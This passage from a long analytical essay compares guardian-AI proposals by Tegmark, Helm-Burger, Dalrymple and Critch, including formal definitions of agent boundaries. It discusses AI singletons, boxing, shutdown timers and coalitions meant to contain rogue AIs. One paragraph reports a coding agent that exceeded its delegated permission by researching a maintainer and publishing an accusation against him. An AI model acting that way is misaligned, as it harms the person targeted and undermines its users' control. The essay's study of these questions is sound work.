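where I is the amount of interference, P is the chance that a rival superintelligence appears, and ε is the largest chance the gatekeeper may accept. If ε is one in a hundred, watching the largest computing centres might be enough. If ε is zero, the gatekeeper may have to control every computer on Earth, and it could still truthfully describe this as the least interference necessary. The designers also have to decide how to measure I. Stopping one research project is a single act, but it may deprive everybody of the cures that the project would have found. In Conn's summary, technological progress under the gatekeeper is "forever stymied".

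Wars, crimes and oppression would continue, because preventing them is not part of the gatekeeper's goal. Neither a murderer nor a dictator who stays away from advanced AI threatens its position. The dictator might even be safer than before. Robots a little less intelligent than people could make good police, so he would need fewer human officers who might refuse an order, and the gatekeeper would stop his victims from building a superintelligence to free themselves. The gatekeeper would also leave one of Yudkowsky's hell polises alone, as long as its rulers tortured people without superintelligent help.

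The gatekeeper is therefore an odd version of Nozick's night-watchman state, which holds a monopoly on force in order to protect people's rights. The gatekeeper preserves its supremacy but does not protect those rights. It lets people violate each other's boundaries in ordinary ways, yet it stops a researcher who is writing a program on her own computer and has not yet harmed anyone. Its defenders would have to treat the risk she imposes on everyone else as a violation in itself, or acknowledge that the ban is an exception, made because a mistake could kill everyone.

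Tegmark's "protector god", at the opposite extreme from the gatekeeper, is a practically all-knowing and all-powerful AI that tries to make people as happy as possible. It acts only in ways that preserve their feeling of being in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. It might secretly prevent a war, for example, and leave the people it saved with the mistaken belief that they were in control. Under the gatekeeper, people really do control most of their affairs, even those they manage badly.

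In Tegmark's "libertarian utopia", humans, uploads, people merged with machines and superintelligences live in peace because they respect property rights. There is no ban on new superintelligences. Yudkowsky's question to Egan applies here, since a single powerful aggressor who stopped respecting other people's property could end that peace.

### Helm-Burger's second prohibition

Nathan Helm-Burger, who has worked on tests of whether AI could help people make biological weapons, independently came up with something close to the gatekeeper. He named it "Guardian AI" in a comment under Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. He drew on novels by Charles Stross in which a powerful AI intervenes in human affairs only to prevent the creation of other powerful, self-improving AIs. Helm-Burger would add a ban on self-replicating weapons, which include engineered germs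 and, in future, perhaps tiny machines that copy themselves.

His essay *A Path to Human Autonomy* explains why he singles out these two dangers. A small group anywhere can start either one, and it can spread across the world before anyone can respond. He points out that treaties have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but not completely prevented it. Partial success would not be enough if a single failure could end civilisation. Most murders and even most invasions are different, because the harm does not multiply by itself and other people have time to resist.

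In the comment, Helm-Burger wrote that the ban on self-replicating weapons was probably necessary to prevent extinction and probably feasible, but that general peacekeeping made the idea "a lot thornier". Another commenter's example supports him. In it, a state begins killing a regional ethnic group, and the group tries to secede. The guardian has to decide whether to intervene and whether to let other countries do so. Whatever it decides, it takes a position on who rightfully governs the region, which it would not have to do to enforce a ban on releasing engineered smallpox.

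A guardian with only two prohibitions would still have to decide what counts as a violation. A laboratory may keep a dangerous virus to make a vaccine. Self-improvement in AI is a matter of degree, since programmers already use AI to write code for new AI. Helm-Burger estimated in the essay that coding assistants were then speeding up the work by 5–20%, and warned that a jump to more than 100% could set off explosive progress. A guardian would need to set a threshold, and the right one might change as methods improved.

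He rejects the permanent halt in Tegmark's scenario. He grants that a sufficiently powerful AI could impose one by universal coercion, but says this would sacrifice much of the good in humanity's future. In the long run he wants society to include digital people, who are conscious minds with human values that run on computers and can improve themselves. Any rogue AI would then have to catch up with them. A Guardian AI that kept forbidding all other powerful self-improving minds would forbid these people too. To allow them, it would need an exemption or a set retirement date.

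Helm-Burger saw two likely ways for such a guardian to appear. One country or organisation might gain a decisive strategic advantage and launch it alone, or a coalition of powers might set up a "Guardian Council" of AIs and human overseers. The council would have to watch its own founders constantly, because each would be tempted to break away and seize the lead. He doubted that this would be stable for long, but thought it might be a step towards something sturdier. He admitted that he had no clear plan for who should govern powerful AI, and said he wouldn't trust even Swiss officials with that much power.

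### The price of a narrow mandate

If a government used ordinary weapons to drive a million of its citizens into labour camps, Tegmark's gatekeeper would do nothing. Helm-Burger's guardian would act only if the government also released an engineered plague or built a forbidden AI. Goertzel's Nanny would have grounds to intervene once prisoners began to die, and Yudkowsky's Sysop would have stopped the guards from using force on anyone. Neyman's longer list of duties includes preventing genocide, so his night watchman might have to decide whether the camps amounted to genocide.

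Rival governments could probably agree on the gatekeeper's rule more easily than on any of the others, because it requires no shared view of borders, crimes or rights. The people in the camps would get very little from it. They would be safe from a hostile superintelligence, like everyone else, but would still depend on whatever help other countries chose to send.

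## Dalrymple's night-watchman singleton and why he moved away from it

In August 2022 David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, suggested a guardian that would protect everyone's boundaries and still let people own AIs. He called it a "night watchman Singleton". It would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton, but it would only ensure a baseline of security for its citizens, who might include AIs as well as people. The LessWrong post *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) collects his remarks. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of something that works.)

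Tegmark's gatekeeper forbids rival superintelligences, whereas Dalrymple thought everyone could have their own AI if and only if a night watchman stopped the owners from going to war. He intended the night watchman for the time after the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody's AI could still destroy civilisation. He had a separate plan for surviving that period, but by 2026 he no longer thought it politically possible. He now puts his hopes in a group of AIs instead of a single guardian.

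### The worst-off citizen

Dalrymple's guardian would give each citizen two scores. One measures how far anything has violated the citizen's boundaries, and the other measures how far the citizen falls short of a baseline of natural resources. Both are zero when nothing is wrong and negative otherwise. The guardian's objective is the lowest score that any citizen has, so it tries to maximise

U = minᵢ min(bᵢ, rᵢ)

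where bᵢ is citizen i's boundary score and rᵢ is the same citizen's resource score.

Suppose three citizens all have enough resources. Under policy A, the guardian leaves the first two alone and fails to protect the third from a serious assault. Under policy B, it prevents the assault by methods that hurt all three almost as badly.

| Policy | Citizen 1 | Citizen 2 | Citizen 3 | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
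| A | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| B | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −27 |

A guardian that maximises the minimum chooses B, and one that maximises the sum chooses A. Dalrymple's guardian would therefore seriously harm two bystanders to make the third citizen slightly better off. Adding a million more bystanders at −9 would not change its choice, because the minimum would still be −9.

Maximising the sum can also sacrifice individuals. If policy B left each citizen at only −4, its total would be −12, and a guardian that maximised the sum would still let the third citizen suffer the assault. With enough citizens, it would accept one person's torture to spare everyone else a scratch. Under Dalrymple's rule, gains to others can't outweigh a loss to the person who is worst off, however many others there are. This protects a small minority much better than the majority test in Goertzel's AI Nanny. But neither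 rule contains Nozick's side constraints, which would forbid the guardian from harming the bystanders at all.

The minimum also ignores everyone except the worst-off citizen. If one prisoner is at −10 and the guardian cannot help, everyone else could fall to −10 without changing the score. With eight billion citizens, somebody is probably always in that position. The usual fix is to compare the second-worst-off citizens when the worst-off are tied, then the third-worst, and so on. The guardian would then take the others into account, but it would still choose B over A.

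The resource score moves the guardian further from Nozick's night-watchman state. The guardian could take water from a landowner for a thirsty neighbour whenever the landowner's loss scored less badly than the neighbour's thirst. Somebody would have to rate thirst, trespass and broken bones on a single scale and set the baseline. When Dalrymple described a similar minimum a few months later, his example was enough resources for people to keep at least their previous standard of living, which would guarantee more to rich people than to poor people.

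### A short list for a limited time

Dalrymple's plan for the acute risk period had to work before any night watchman existed. In *AI Neorealism* (2022), he asked how to build an AI that would help end that period ethically without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. He answered the same month, writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022).

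People would first write, with AI help, a formal model of the world that human scientists could understand as well as they understand existing science. Representatives of different groups would specify in the model's language what they wanted and what must not happen. A powerful AI would then search for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and for a proof that the policy would very probably meet the specification if the model was right. A separate program would check the proof. If the representatives approved, they would use the policy for a fixed period. They would have to understand the model and the specification, but not the policy itself, which might be hopelessly complicated.

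The plan rests on four hypotheses. Three are that science can supply a good enough model, that computers can check such proofs, and that a time limit can prevent lock-in. The fourth, the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, concerns what the specification has to contain. "Deontic" means to do with what is permitted or forbidden. Dalrymple supposed that there is a set of features, which people can understand, that give every possible history of the world over a finite period a list of scores

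f₁, f₂, …, fₖ ≤ 0

According to the hypothesis, an existential catastrophe is unlikely if all the scores are close to zero, and people can probably keep them all close to zero with technology that is feasible given current science. The second claim rules out useless lists, such as a ban on anyone ever doing anything, which might be very safe but impossible to carry out.

Such a list would demand much less than everything humanity would endorse on reflection, the target of Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, but more than "don't kill everyone". Dalrymple hoped to derive the list from boundaries, because the researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant had made progress on defining them mathematically. In January 2023, according to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), his favourite goal for an AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which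 he considered far less ambitious than teaching it human values.

*Safety First* (2024), another post about the hypothesis, quotes the analogy that a person who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. It also notes that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding rules that would be safe for a few weeks, but warns that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Yet Dalrymple had suggested that the founders might run the system for decades. Over 30 years, a slow danger left off the list might do great harm, even if it did none in the first month.

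His *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) adds two limits on the AI's power. The first is a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button, so people could change course each time the timer ran out. This is a better amendment rule than Goertzel's handover, though it works only if the specification has kept most people physically and mentally intact. The second is a cap on the AI's score. An AI built to minimize the chance of catastrophe can always use more power, since more control might raise the chance of safety from 98% to 98.1%. If the score stops rising at 98%, more power wouldn't improve it, but the builders would have to decide whether they could accept a 2% chance of catastrophe.

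### Violence and pandemics, but not cancer

Dalrymple used three causes of death to show how little ethics the system would need. It could stop people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer. A bullet or a virus enters the body from outside, but a tumour grows inside it, so an AI that removed the tumour would cross the boundary it was supposed to preserve. Doctors could still treat the patient with her consent.

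The contrast is less clear for some cancers. If a factory's smoke gives a neighbour lung cancer, the smoke crossed her boundary years before the tumour appeared. The guardian could act against the factory, but it would have to decide how much smoke counts as a violation.

Pandemics also make the guardian's job bigger than it looks. A natural virus has no intentions, and perhaps nobody is to blame for the outbreak. If the virus still violates boundaries, so does a roof that falls in an earthquake, and the guardian would have the job that Brian Atkins wanted to give the Sysop. Dalrymple could exclude earthquakes by counting only violations that an agent causes, but then the guardian would ignore natural plagues.

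The list of protected beings matters just as much. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple's interviewer suggested that the important boundaries were mainly those of humans, to some degree those of animals and plants, and maybe those of nations and institutions. The interviewer also thought that protecting them would achieve much, but not all, of what people mean by AI safety. Dalrymple replied by dividing morality into concern, respect and cooperation, following the philosopher Garrett Cullity. A guardian of boundaries would mostly enforce respect.

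Under the 2022 objective, adding one kind of citizen could change everything the guardian does. If chickens counted as citizens, the worst-off citizen would probably be a chicken in a factory farm, and the guardian would have to deal with the farms before it did anything for people.

### What a list can miss

One reader of the compilation doubted that any finite set of prohibitions could ensure human survival. In the reader's example, AIs peacefully take over the whole economy and wait until people have forgotten how to run it. The AIs then stop maintaining the machines, and everybody starves even though no AI has touched anyone.

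The compilation's author replied that if the AIs had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That reply works only if they had promised. Dalrymple's resource score doesn't cover the case where they hadn't, because it covers only access to natural resources. People could have plenty of land and water and still starve because nobody remembered how to farm. The list would need another item, such as a duty to keep human skills alive or to give notice before stopping work, and the reader could then look for another case it misses. The objection shows that a list has to cover dependence as well as attack, but it doesn't refute deontic sufficiency, which requires only that catastrophe be unlikely.

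A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* raised a harder case, in which AI-generated persuasion drives everyone effectively insane. A specification that forbids this would have to distinguish misleading persuasion from persuasion that helps people see the truth. The commenter doubted that anyone could do this without first specifying human values or solving deep problems in philosophy.

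Dalrymple replied that the boxed AI would argue only about whether a plan met the specification, never about what people ought to want. The plan would also lose points for making the world diverge from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. Because the model would treat human behaviour as deeply uncertain, the surest way to limit the divergence would be to leave people alone rather than control them. He admitted that somebody could remove this protection and add a detailed model of how people respond to language. The commenter still objected that almost anything a powerful AI does will change people's lives in unpredictable ways, and that Dalrymple had not explained how to penalise propaganda without also penalising useful work. This objection seems right, because defining "divergence" requires deciding which changes to people's minds matter.

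Even a perfect list would not help if the guardian broke down. Dalrymple acknowledged in 2022 that a single robustness failure by the night watchman would be irrecoverable, since nothing else would be strong enough to take over. Even a small yearly chance of failure adds up over many years, just as small risks add up across Yudkowsky's many polises.

### The agreement it needed

The Open Agency Architecture would not help if somebody else built an unsafe superintelligence first. To prevent that, Dalrymple proposed in 2023 a limit on computing power that would apply almost everywhere, enforced by monitoring. He did not want a world government, but countries would have to negotiate the AI's objectives. In *AI Neorealism* he had been optimistic that countries could agree on a good enough strategy once one existed.

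He proposed that the parties bargain from a starting point called the random dictator. If they fail to agree, a lottery picks one of them to decide everything, so each accepts only a deal they prefer to the lottery. Another commenter found a serious flaw in this. Suppose one person in a thousand is a fanatic who would use the AI to torture all heretics as cruelly as possible. Everyone else then faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of that torture if the talks fail, and might concede a great deal to avoid it, with worse threats winning the fanatic larger concessions. Ruling out torture before the bargaining began would remove the threat, but somebody would then have to draw the boundaries without the authority of an agreement among the parties.

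### The premise he gave up

Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on these ideas at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), he explained why he had cancelled a competition for a team that would develop AI systems to use the programme's tools. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought ordinary commercial models would soon be able to do most of the work. ARIA would instead expand the tools, which help people and AIs prove that software does what it should. His first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

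That was a change of method, and Dalrymple said he still believed in the programme's vision as strongly as before. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, the programme later made a more fundamental change when it also dropped a planned round of trials in physical systems, because AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available.

By January 2026, Dalrymple saw little hope in international governance, which he had strongly supported in 2023. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a dialogue by Vals and davidad (Dalrymple), he said that governments had lost interest, anyone could download increasingly capable models, and China was making progress on its own chips. He now expected many superintelligent agents, some good and some dangerous.

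Dalrymple handed the programme to his colleague Nora Ammann in spring 2026, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (April 2026). The handover is poor evidence of disillusionment, because ARIA's directors usually serve three years, he had served almost three, and he stayed on as a technical adviser.

Dalrymple explained his change of view in *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said that all his work from 2022 to 2025 assumed that every country and company with enough computing power to be dangerous would use AI safely under an international agreement. Then Reuters reported a huge Chinese effort to do without ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips. Dalrymple thinks that, almost regardless of whether the effort succeeds, China's leaders have less reason to agree to a slowdown as long as they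 have reason to think it will.

Each side also weighs the danger that its own AI will turn on it against the danger that its rival will secretly break the deal and win. Dalrymple thinks governments now see the first danger as smaller. If everyone believed that the chance of catastrophe was 50% or more, he said, it would be easy to agree not to build such an AI. His pessimism about treaties therefore depends partly on other people sharing his optimism about AI. He considers it conceivable but unlikely that a frightening accident will change their minds.

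Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of doom fell from 70-something percent in 2022 to below 5%. Much of the drop comes from his long conversations with recent models, which he believes are becoming wise. He warned listeners not to adopt his confidence, because they had not had the experience that persuaded him.

### What he kept

Dalrymple still thinks his architecture is technically feasible. People could isolate a superintelligence and ask it only for solutions it can prove are the single best answer, which would leave it no room to hide anything in them. He guesses that problems with such solutions account for 5–12% of GDP. If he could set one policy for everybody, he would pause for about 12 years. He also thinks the United States and China could still agree to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from the public, because the agreement would let both go on racing.

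He has also kept the moral idea behind boundaries. In his dialogue with Vals, he expected independent minds to converge on principles such as non-coercion. He said on Cognitive Revolution that aligned AIs should refuse to help the meat industry, which he considers atrocious, but should not destroy it, because that would violate property norms. He accepts cameras on public streets but not surveillance inside homes.

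The 2022 objective is harder to reconcile with Dalrymple's present views. Under it, a night watchman would judge every outcome by one number, the score of the worst-off citizen. In the dialogue with Vals, Dalrymple said that optimising single-dimensional measures of the world is essentially "the root of all evil".

Dalrymple now hopes that aligned AIs will form a coalition strong enough to contain rogue ones. The formal tools would let its members prove things to one another. He thinks the coalition should have between five and 31 centres of power, so that no single failure is fatal but they can still agree on changes to global norms. In his view, a dictatorship has too few and the United Nations too many. The range comes from an analysis he did years ago, never wrote up and mostly cannot remember, so it is little more than a guess.

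Dalrymple illustrated the advantage over a single guardian by imagining 20 AIs, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting on any given day. If they fail independently, the chance that 11 or more defect on the same day is about 2 in 10²⁸. If they all share one flaw, that chance could be as high as one in a thousand, so he wants the members built on different models.

If the coalition became stronger than everyone else and made decisions through one council, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Dalrymple has no firm account of how the coalition would start, and called this a gap in his strategy. He still worries about a war between two strong coalitions, one of five scenarios in his remaining estimate of doom. In 2022 he wanted a night watchman in place before everyone got an AI, to stop the AIs' owners from fighting such a war.

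## Critch's formal definition of a boundary

Dalrymple credits the mathematics of boundaries to Andrew Critch, who published a formal definition on LessWrong in October 2022. Critch describes an agent's boundary in terms of cause and information, so a guardian could, in principle, find it by measurement under any government.

A guardian could instead take its boundaries from the law, which already defines where a farm ends and what counts as an assault. A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* thought this would make the system easier to introduce, and pointed out that property and the powers of towns depend on local law and custom anyway. But a guardian that relied on the law alone would protect only what the local government chose to protect. If a parliament removed a minority's legal protection against violence, the guardian would have no reason to act. The reader guessed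 that boundaries that don't depend on law might be enough to preserve life, which is where deferring to a government would be most dangerous.

*Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* quotes Critch's aim of treating boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. He argued that outsiders can observe a boundary by counting the bits of information that cross it, but usually have to infer a preference from behaviour. One critic replied that preferences can be visible too, as they might be in a program with public source code, but granted that boundaries are usually easier to see from outside.

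Critch's interest in boundaries began with bargaining. Theories of bargaining often start from what each side gets if the talks fail, and Critch pointed out that this fallback means little unless something protects it. A family can refuse a bad offer for its house and go on living there only if something stops the buyer from burning it down. The fanatic in Dalrymple's bargaining scheme exploited a fallback that nothing protected. Critch suspects that groups of living things tend to settle on respect for boundaries because very different creatures can share the concept. He called this speculation, though he thinks it may be possible to prove a theorem along these lines.

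### Inside, outside and between

Critch uses the word "boundary" broadly. His examples in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. Each approximately separates causes on one side from effects on the other.

In his model, the world moves forward in steps, and its state at the next step depends only on its state now. He splits that state into four parts:

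- V, the viscera, is the inside of the agent, such as a person's brain and organs.
- A, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the inside mostly controls, such as a moving hand.
- P, the passive boundary, is the part that the environment mostly controls, such as the light-sensitive cells of the eye.
- E, the environment, is everything else.

Ideally, A and P together form a Markov blanket, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's term for a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest. If a prisoner learns about the world only through letters, the letters are a Markov blanket, because anyone who has read them all can predict the prisoner's beliefs about an election as well as someone who also knows the real result. Chris Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language version of Critch's definition, gives the example of light,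 which affects a person's brain only by striking the eyes, which then send signals to the brain.

Because real boundaries leak, Critch asks how much a boundary leaks in each direction. Lakin gives the examples of viruses that get past the body's defences and brain waves that spread outwards.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch measures leaks with conditional mutual information. The expression I(X; Y | Z) stands for the number of bits that X reveals about Y to somebody who already knows Z. If V′, A′, P′ and E′ are the states of the four parts one step later, then

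infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

Infiltration is the influence the environment has on the agent's inside and actions without going through the passive boundary. Exfiltration is the influence the inside has on the outside world without going through the agent's actions. The blanket is perfect if both are zero.

Suppose somebody flips a fair coin in another room, and nothing in a woman's V, A or P gives any hint of the result. An implant copies the result straight into her brain. Before the copy, an observer who knew everything about her would have been uncertain by 1 bit about the coin. Afterwards the observer could read the answer from V′, so the infiltration is 1 bit. If the implant gets the result wrong 10% of the time, the infiltration is

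1 − H(0.1) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty that the errors leave behind. If the implant is wrong half the time, its output is noise and the infiltration is zero.

If the woman had no implant and looked at the coin instead, the result would reach her eye, which is part of P, and then her brain one step later. By then P would already contain the result, so E would add no information and the infiltration would be zero, even though she had learned the same fact.

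The formulas measure information, which is a poor guide to harm. This is an inference from the definition, supported by a simple calculation. If a gunman has a one-in-a-thousand chance of shooting the woman today, the uncertainty about whether he will is about 0.011 bits, so the shooting can contribute at most that much infiltration. An implant that played her an unwanted song would contribute far more. A regime that sedated everyone at nine every night without exception might contribute nothing, because V, A and P would already be enough to predict the sedation. A guardian would need some other way to decide which leaks matter.

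Critch also leaves open how to combine the leaks at different times, though he suggests an average or a maximum, among other options. The choice matters because an average taken every second over an 80-year life would cover about 2.5 billion steps, so one attack would barely change it.

### The agent's own decisions

Because a sealed bottle also has a boundary, Critch's definition of a living system adds that the inside and the boundary together must carry out a decision-making process that keeps the whole arrangement going. He represents this process by a decision rule, which takes V, A and P and gives the probabilities of V′ and A′. The rule doesn't use E, so it can describe the agent perfectly only if there is no infiltration. Critch measures any error in the description. A living system survives as long as its decisions keep the rule roughly accurate, given a hospitable enough environment.

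This addition may not exclude enough. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock has a reasonably clear boundary, which usually lasts longer than a living thing's. A rock hardly makes decisions, but the rule "stay as you are" describes it almost perfectly and also keeps it intact. Critch could exclude rocks by limiting which rules count as decisions, but his error formula doesn't, because it measures how well a rule predicts behaviour, not how clever the behaviour is. The guardian would therefore need another way to decide whose boundaries to enforce.

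Critch uses the decision rule to distinguish consensual boundary crossings from violations. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and Bailey opens up in accordance with it, Alex's DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Lakin's version drops this distinction and defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket.

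### Surgery and the limits of consent

Dalrymple used surgery to explain why the distinction matters. A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut her open to remove a tumour. A guardian that protected her skin but did not account for consent would stop the operation, and she could not override it. Critch therefore hoped to define "boundary protocols", procedures for agents to open their boundaries to one another. Dalrymple said in February 2024 that these would be strictly better than boundaries alone if they worked, but that he did not see how to work out the mathematics.

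Surgery also shows why the decision rule cannot replace such a protocol. The rule describes what the patient does at each moment, given her state at that moment. Under anaesthetic she decides nothing, so the guardian would have to rely on what she decided beforehand. It would need a record of her consent and a way to tell whether the surgeon was still doing what she had agreed to. These requirements are inferences from the case, but Critch gives a similar example. A householder lets an electrician in to mend a thermostat. If the electrician then uses the thermostat to send emails from the householder's account, that is a violation, even though the householder agreed to the visit.

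AI agents already often exceed their permission. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 failures in interactions between people and AI agents, and classed 261 of them (38%) as boundary violations, meaning that the agent went beyond what its user understood they had delegated. In one case, a software project rejected a coding agent's contribution because an AI had written it. The agent looked up information about the project's maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Critch's formula would not capture this failure, because the post did not have to bypass anybody's senses. The agent lacked permission, which a boundary protocol would have to track.

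Consent cannot justify using force against an aggressor. A critic in the compilation objected that killing Hitler in 1940 would have crossed his boundary, yet most people would call it right. Lakin wondered whether the theory needed a rule to minimise the net number of violations, but like Nozick he disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. A guardian that used force only against attackers would have to identify who attacked first, and Critch's two measures do not provide that information.

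### Manipulation and mind-reading

If a lie, a skilfully designed advertisement, a forged video or a threat reaches the brain only through the senses, infiltration is zero, however much damage it does. Critch's formula therefore does not distinguish a message that takes over someone's mind from one that warns her of a fire.

This gap follows directly from the definition. One of Lakin's readers objected that it is little comfort to know that an attacker can hijack a person only through the normal channels. The only technical defence the reader could offer was to live inside a sealed computation with no outside input, perhaps until one had grown wise enough to take some. Lakin agreed that this was a problem and promised a proposal to address it.

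Critch clearly wants to forbid manipulation. In his prose description, an AI would violate a boundary by "messing with the human's perceptions, actions, or viscera (thoughts)" in a way that reduces the person's autonomy. Lakin likewise says, in an essay on formalizing safety, that a mind keeps its integrity only if it can fend off manipulation. But Critch's formula for infiltration contains nothing that corresponds to "messing with."

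The decision rule might help a little. If a cult changed a man so thoroughly that his old rule no longer predicted anything he did, the error would rise. But it might also rise after he got married or went to university. And an ordinary fraud succeeds because the victim applies his usual decision rule to false information. So the rule would miss many lies and flag some good influences, unless somebody added a standard for telling good influence from bad. Dalrymple met the same difficulty when he tried to penalise propaganda.

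A guardian could itself cause exfiltration. In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), Scott Garrabrant described keeping information inside a boundary as maintaining privacy, and keeping outside control out as maintaining free will. If a guardian scans a suspect's brain and stores one previously unknown bit of what it finds, E′ depends directly on V, and the guardian has caused 1 bit of exfiltration. This would not be a violation under Lakin's definition, which counts only infiltration, but it would break a rule that also protected privacy.

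Measuring infiltration may require such a scan. The formula compares what happens inside a person with what an observer would have predicted from V, A and P, so a direct measurement needs data about V. This inference from the formula weakens Critch's claim that outsiders can observe boundaries more easily than preferences. A guardian could reduce the intrusion by studying volunteers and applying what it learned to everybody else, though its estimates would be less accurate.

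A guardian that could predict people very well might have no use for the concept of a boundary. Lakin suggested to Dalrymple that an agent is sovereign to an observer only to the extent that the observer lacks information about its inside. If the observer has a detailed scan of a person's brain and can simulate it, the boundary no longer helps the observer understand the person. Dalrymple hoped to use boundaries to avoid this result. An AI could first use them to identify the humans in its model of the world, and then treat those humans as players with choices of their own, even if it could predict them well enough to see them as scripted characters in a video game. He admitted that he had not thought much about how to do this.

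### Objections to the mathematics

Garrabrant called one of Critch's posts his favourite reading on LessWrong in a year, but he disliked its treatment of time. He thinks an account of agents should not take a sequence of moments as given, because time and boundaries are both largely about which facts screen off which others. Dalrymple also considered Critch's single clock for the whole world "clearly inadequate", and preferred to specify only which events can cause which others. Garrabrant's alternative is harder to work with, and he accepted that a simple notion of time is better than nothing if it lets people say something interesting.

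A more practical problem with the clock is that, under the formula, infiltration depends on how long each step lasts. The woman who looked at the coin had no infiltration because her eye held the result at one step and her brain received it at the next. If each step lasted a minute, the result would get from the table to her brain within one step, and the same glance would count as 1 bit of infiltration. With very short steps, even a bullet would reach her skin at one step and her heart at a later one, so its infiltration could be zero. The shooting would show up only in the decision rule, which would stop describing her once she was dead. The guardian's builders would have to choose a step length, and a bad choice could make harmless events count as violations or let real violations go undetected.

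Garrabrant also doubted that every boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts. When two people shake hands, each hand moves partly because of its owner and partly because of the other person. Critch proposed settling such cases with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors. He would use it to measure how much the inside and the environment each control a feature, then assign the feature to whichever controls it more. Garrabrant replied that this produces a division by definition, but perhaps not a natural one. For a guardian, the difference matters most in close cases, such as whether a man signed a contract or somebody else moved his hand.

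Another objection is that a Markov blanket cannot follow an agent that moves. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, credited it to Sam Eisenstat, and *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates it with a grasshopper that may hop left or right, depending on what it senses. The variables in the example's world model are the contents of small regions of space at particular times. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables, chosen without knowing how events turn out, so it cannot contain the whole grasshopper and nothing else. If it encloses both paths, it contains some empty air, and if it encloses neither, it misses some of the grasshopper. A model that already has a variable for the grasshopper avoids this problem, but then the blanket is no longer needed to find the grasshopper.

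Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) originally concluded from this that all such approaches were doomed. John Wentworth replied that the argument applies only to blankets made by cutting a causal diagram into pieces. A blanket can consist of any variables that make the inside and the outside independent, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is. Demski accepted this and withdrew his endorsement of that conclusion, saying he had wrongly assumed that a blanket must fit onto a causal model.

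The reply created a problem, however, because Critch needs to know which influences go in and which go out. Demski noted that these directions are difficult to recover if the blanket's variables have no clear relation to a causal diagram. One commenter suggested building a second, simpler causal model on top of the physical one, so that interventions in the two models match. That might restore the directions, but someone would still have to construct the simpler model. Demski saw no fundamental reason why respecting a boundary could not be defined mathematically.

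In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues question whether Markov blankets exist in the world. They criticize the neuroscientist Karl Friston's use of Markov blankets to describe how living things keep themselves distinct from their surroundings, and argue that his followers mistake a feature of a statistical model for a physical boundary.

Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. A patient's leg kicks when certain neurons in the spine fire, and those neurons may fire because the doctor taps the knee with a hammer or because the patient's brain sends a command. Once an observer knows that the neurons fired, learning that there was no hammer blow makes a command from the brain more likely. The blanket around the brain's command must therefore include the hammer. This correctly describes the statistical dependence between the variables, but a hammer in the doctor's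 hand is a strange thing to include in the patient's boundary.

Critch avoids that result because he sorts the world into V, A, P and E before measuring anything. But Bruineberg and colleagues also object that somebody has to choose the inside first, and that independence depends on which variables the modeller includes. Both objections apply to Critch too. A defender could reply that different models may reveal different real boundaries, such as one around a cell, another around a body and another around a family. That seems reasonable in biology, but a guardian would still need instructions about which boundary to protect when protecting one means crossing another.

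### Finding boundaries by computer

Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that stable Markov blankets do not fit organisms, because organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. A guardian would need to track a boundary as the material in it changed.

Beck and Ramstead built an algorithm that can do this in simple simulations, described in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). They observe that the presence of a blanket shows only one of exponentially many possible ways to divide a system. Their algorithm looks for a division that gives a simple account of the data. At each moment, it labels every observed element as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment. The labels can change, but an element cannot go from inside the object to the environment without passing through the boundary.

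Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames moving along a fuse, measured at 200 places and 800 points in time. It usually labelled the burning region as the object and the zones just ahead of it and behind it as the boundary. When one flame went out, the object disappeared from the labels. In some runs, however, the algorithm picked out the burned part of the fuse instead. They ran each experiment at least ten times and reported the solution with the best statistical score.

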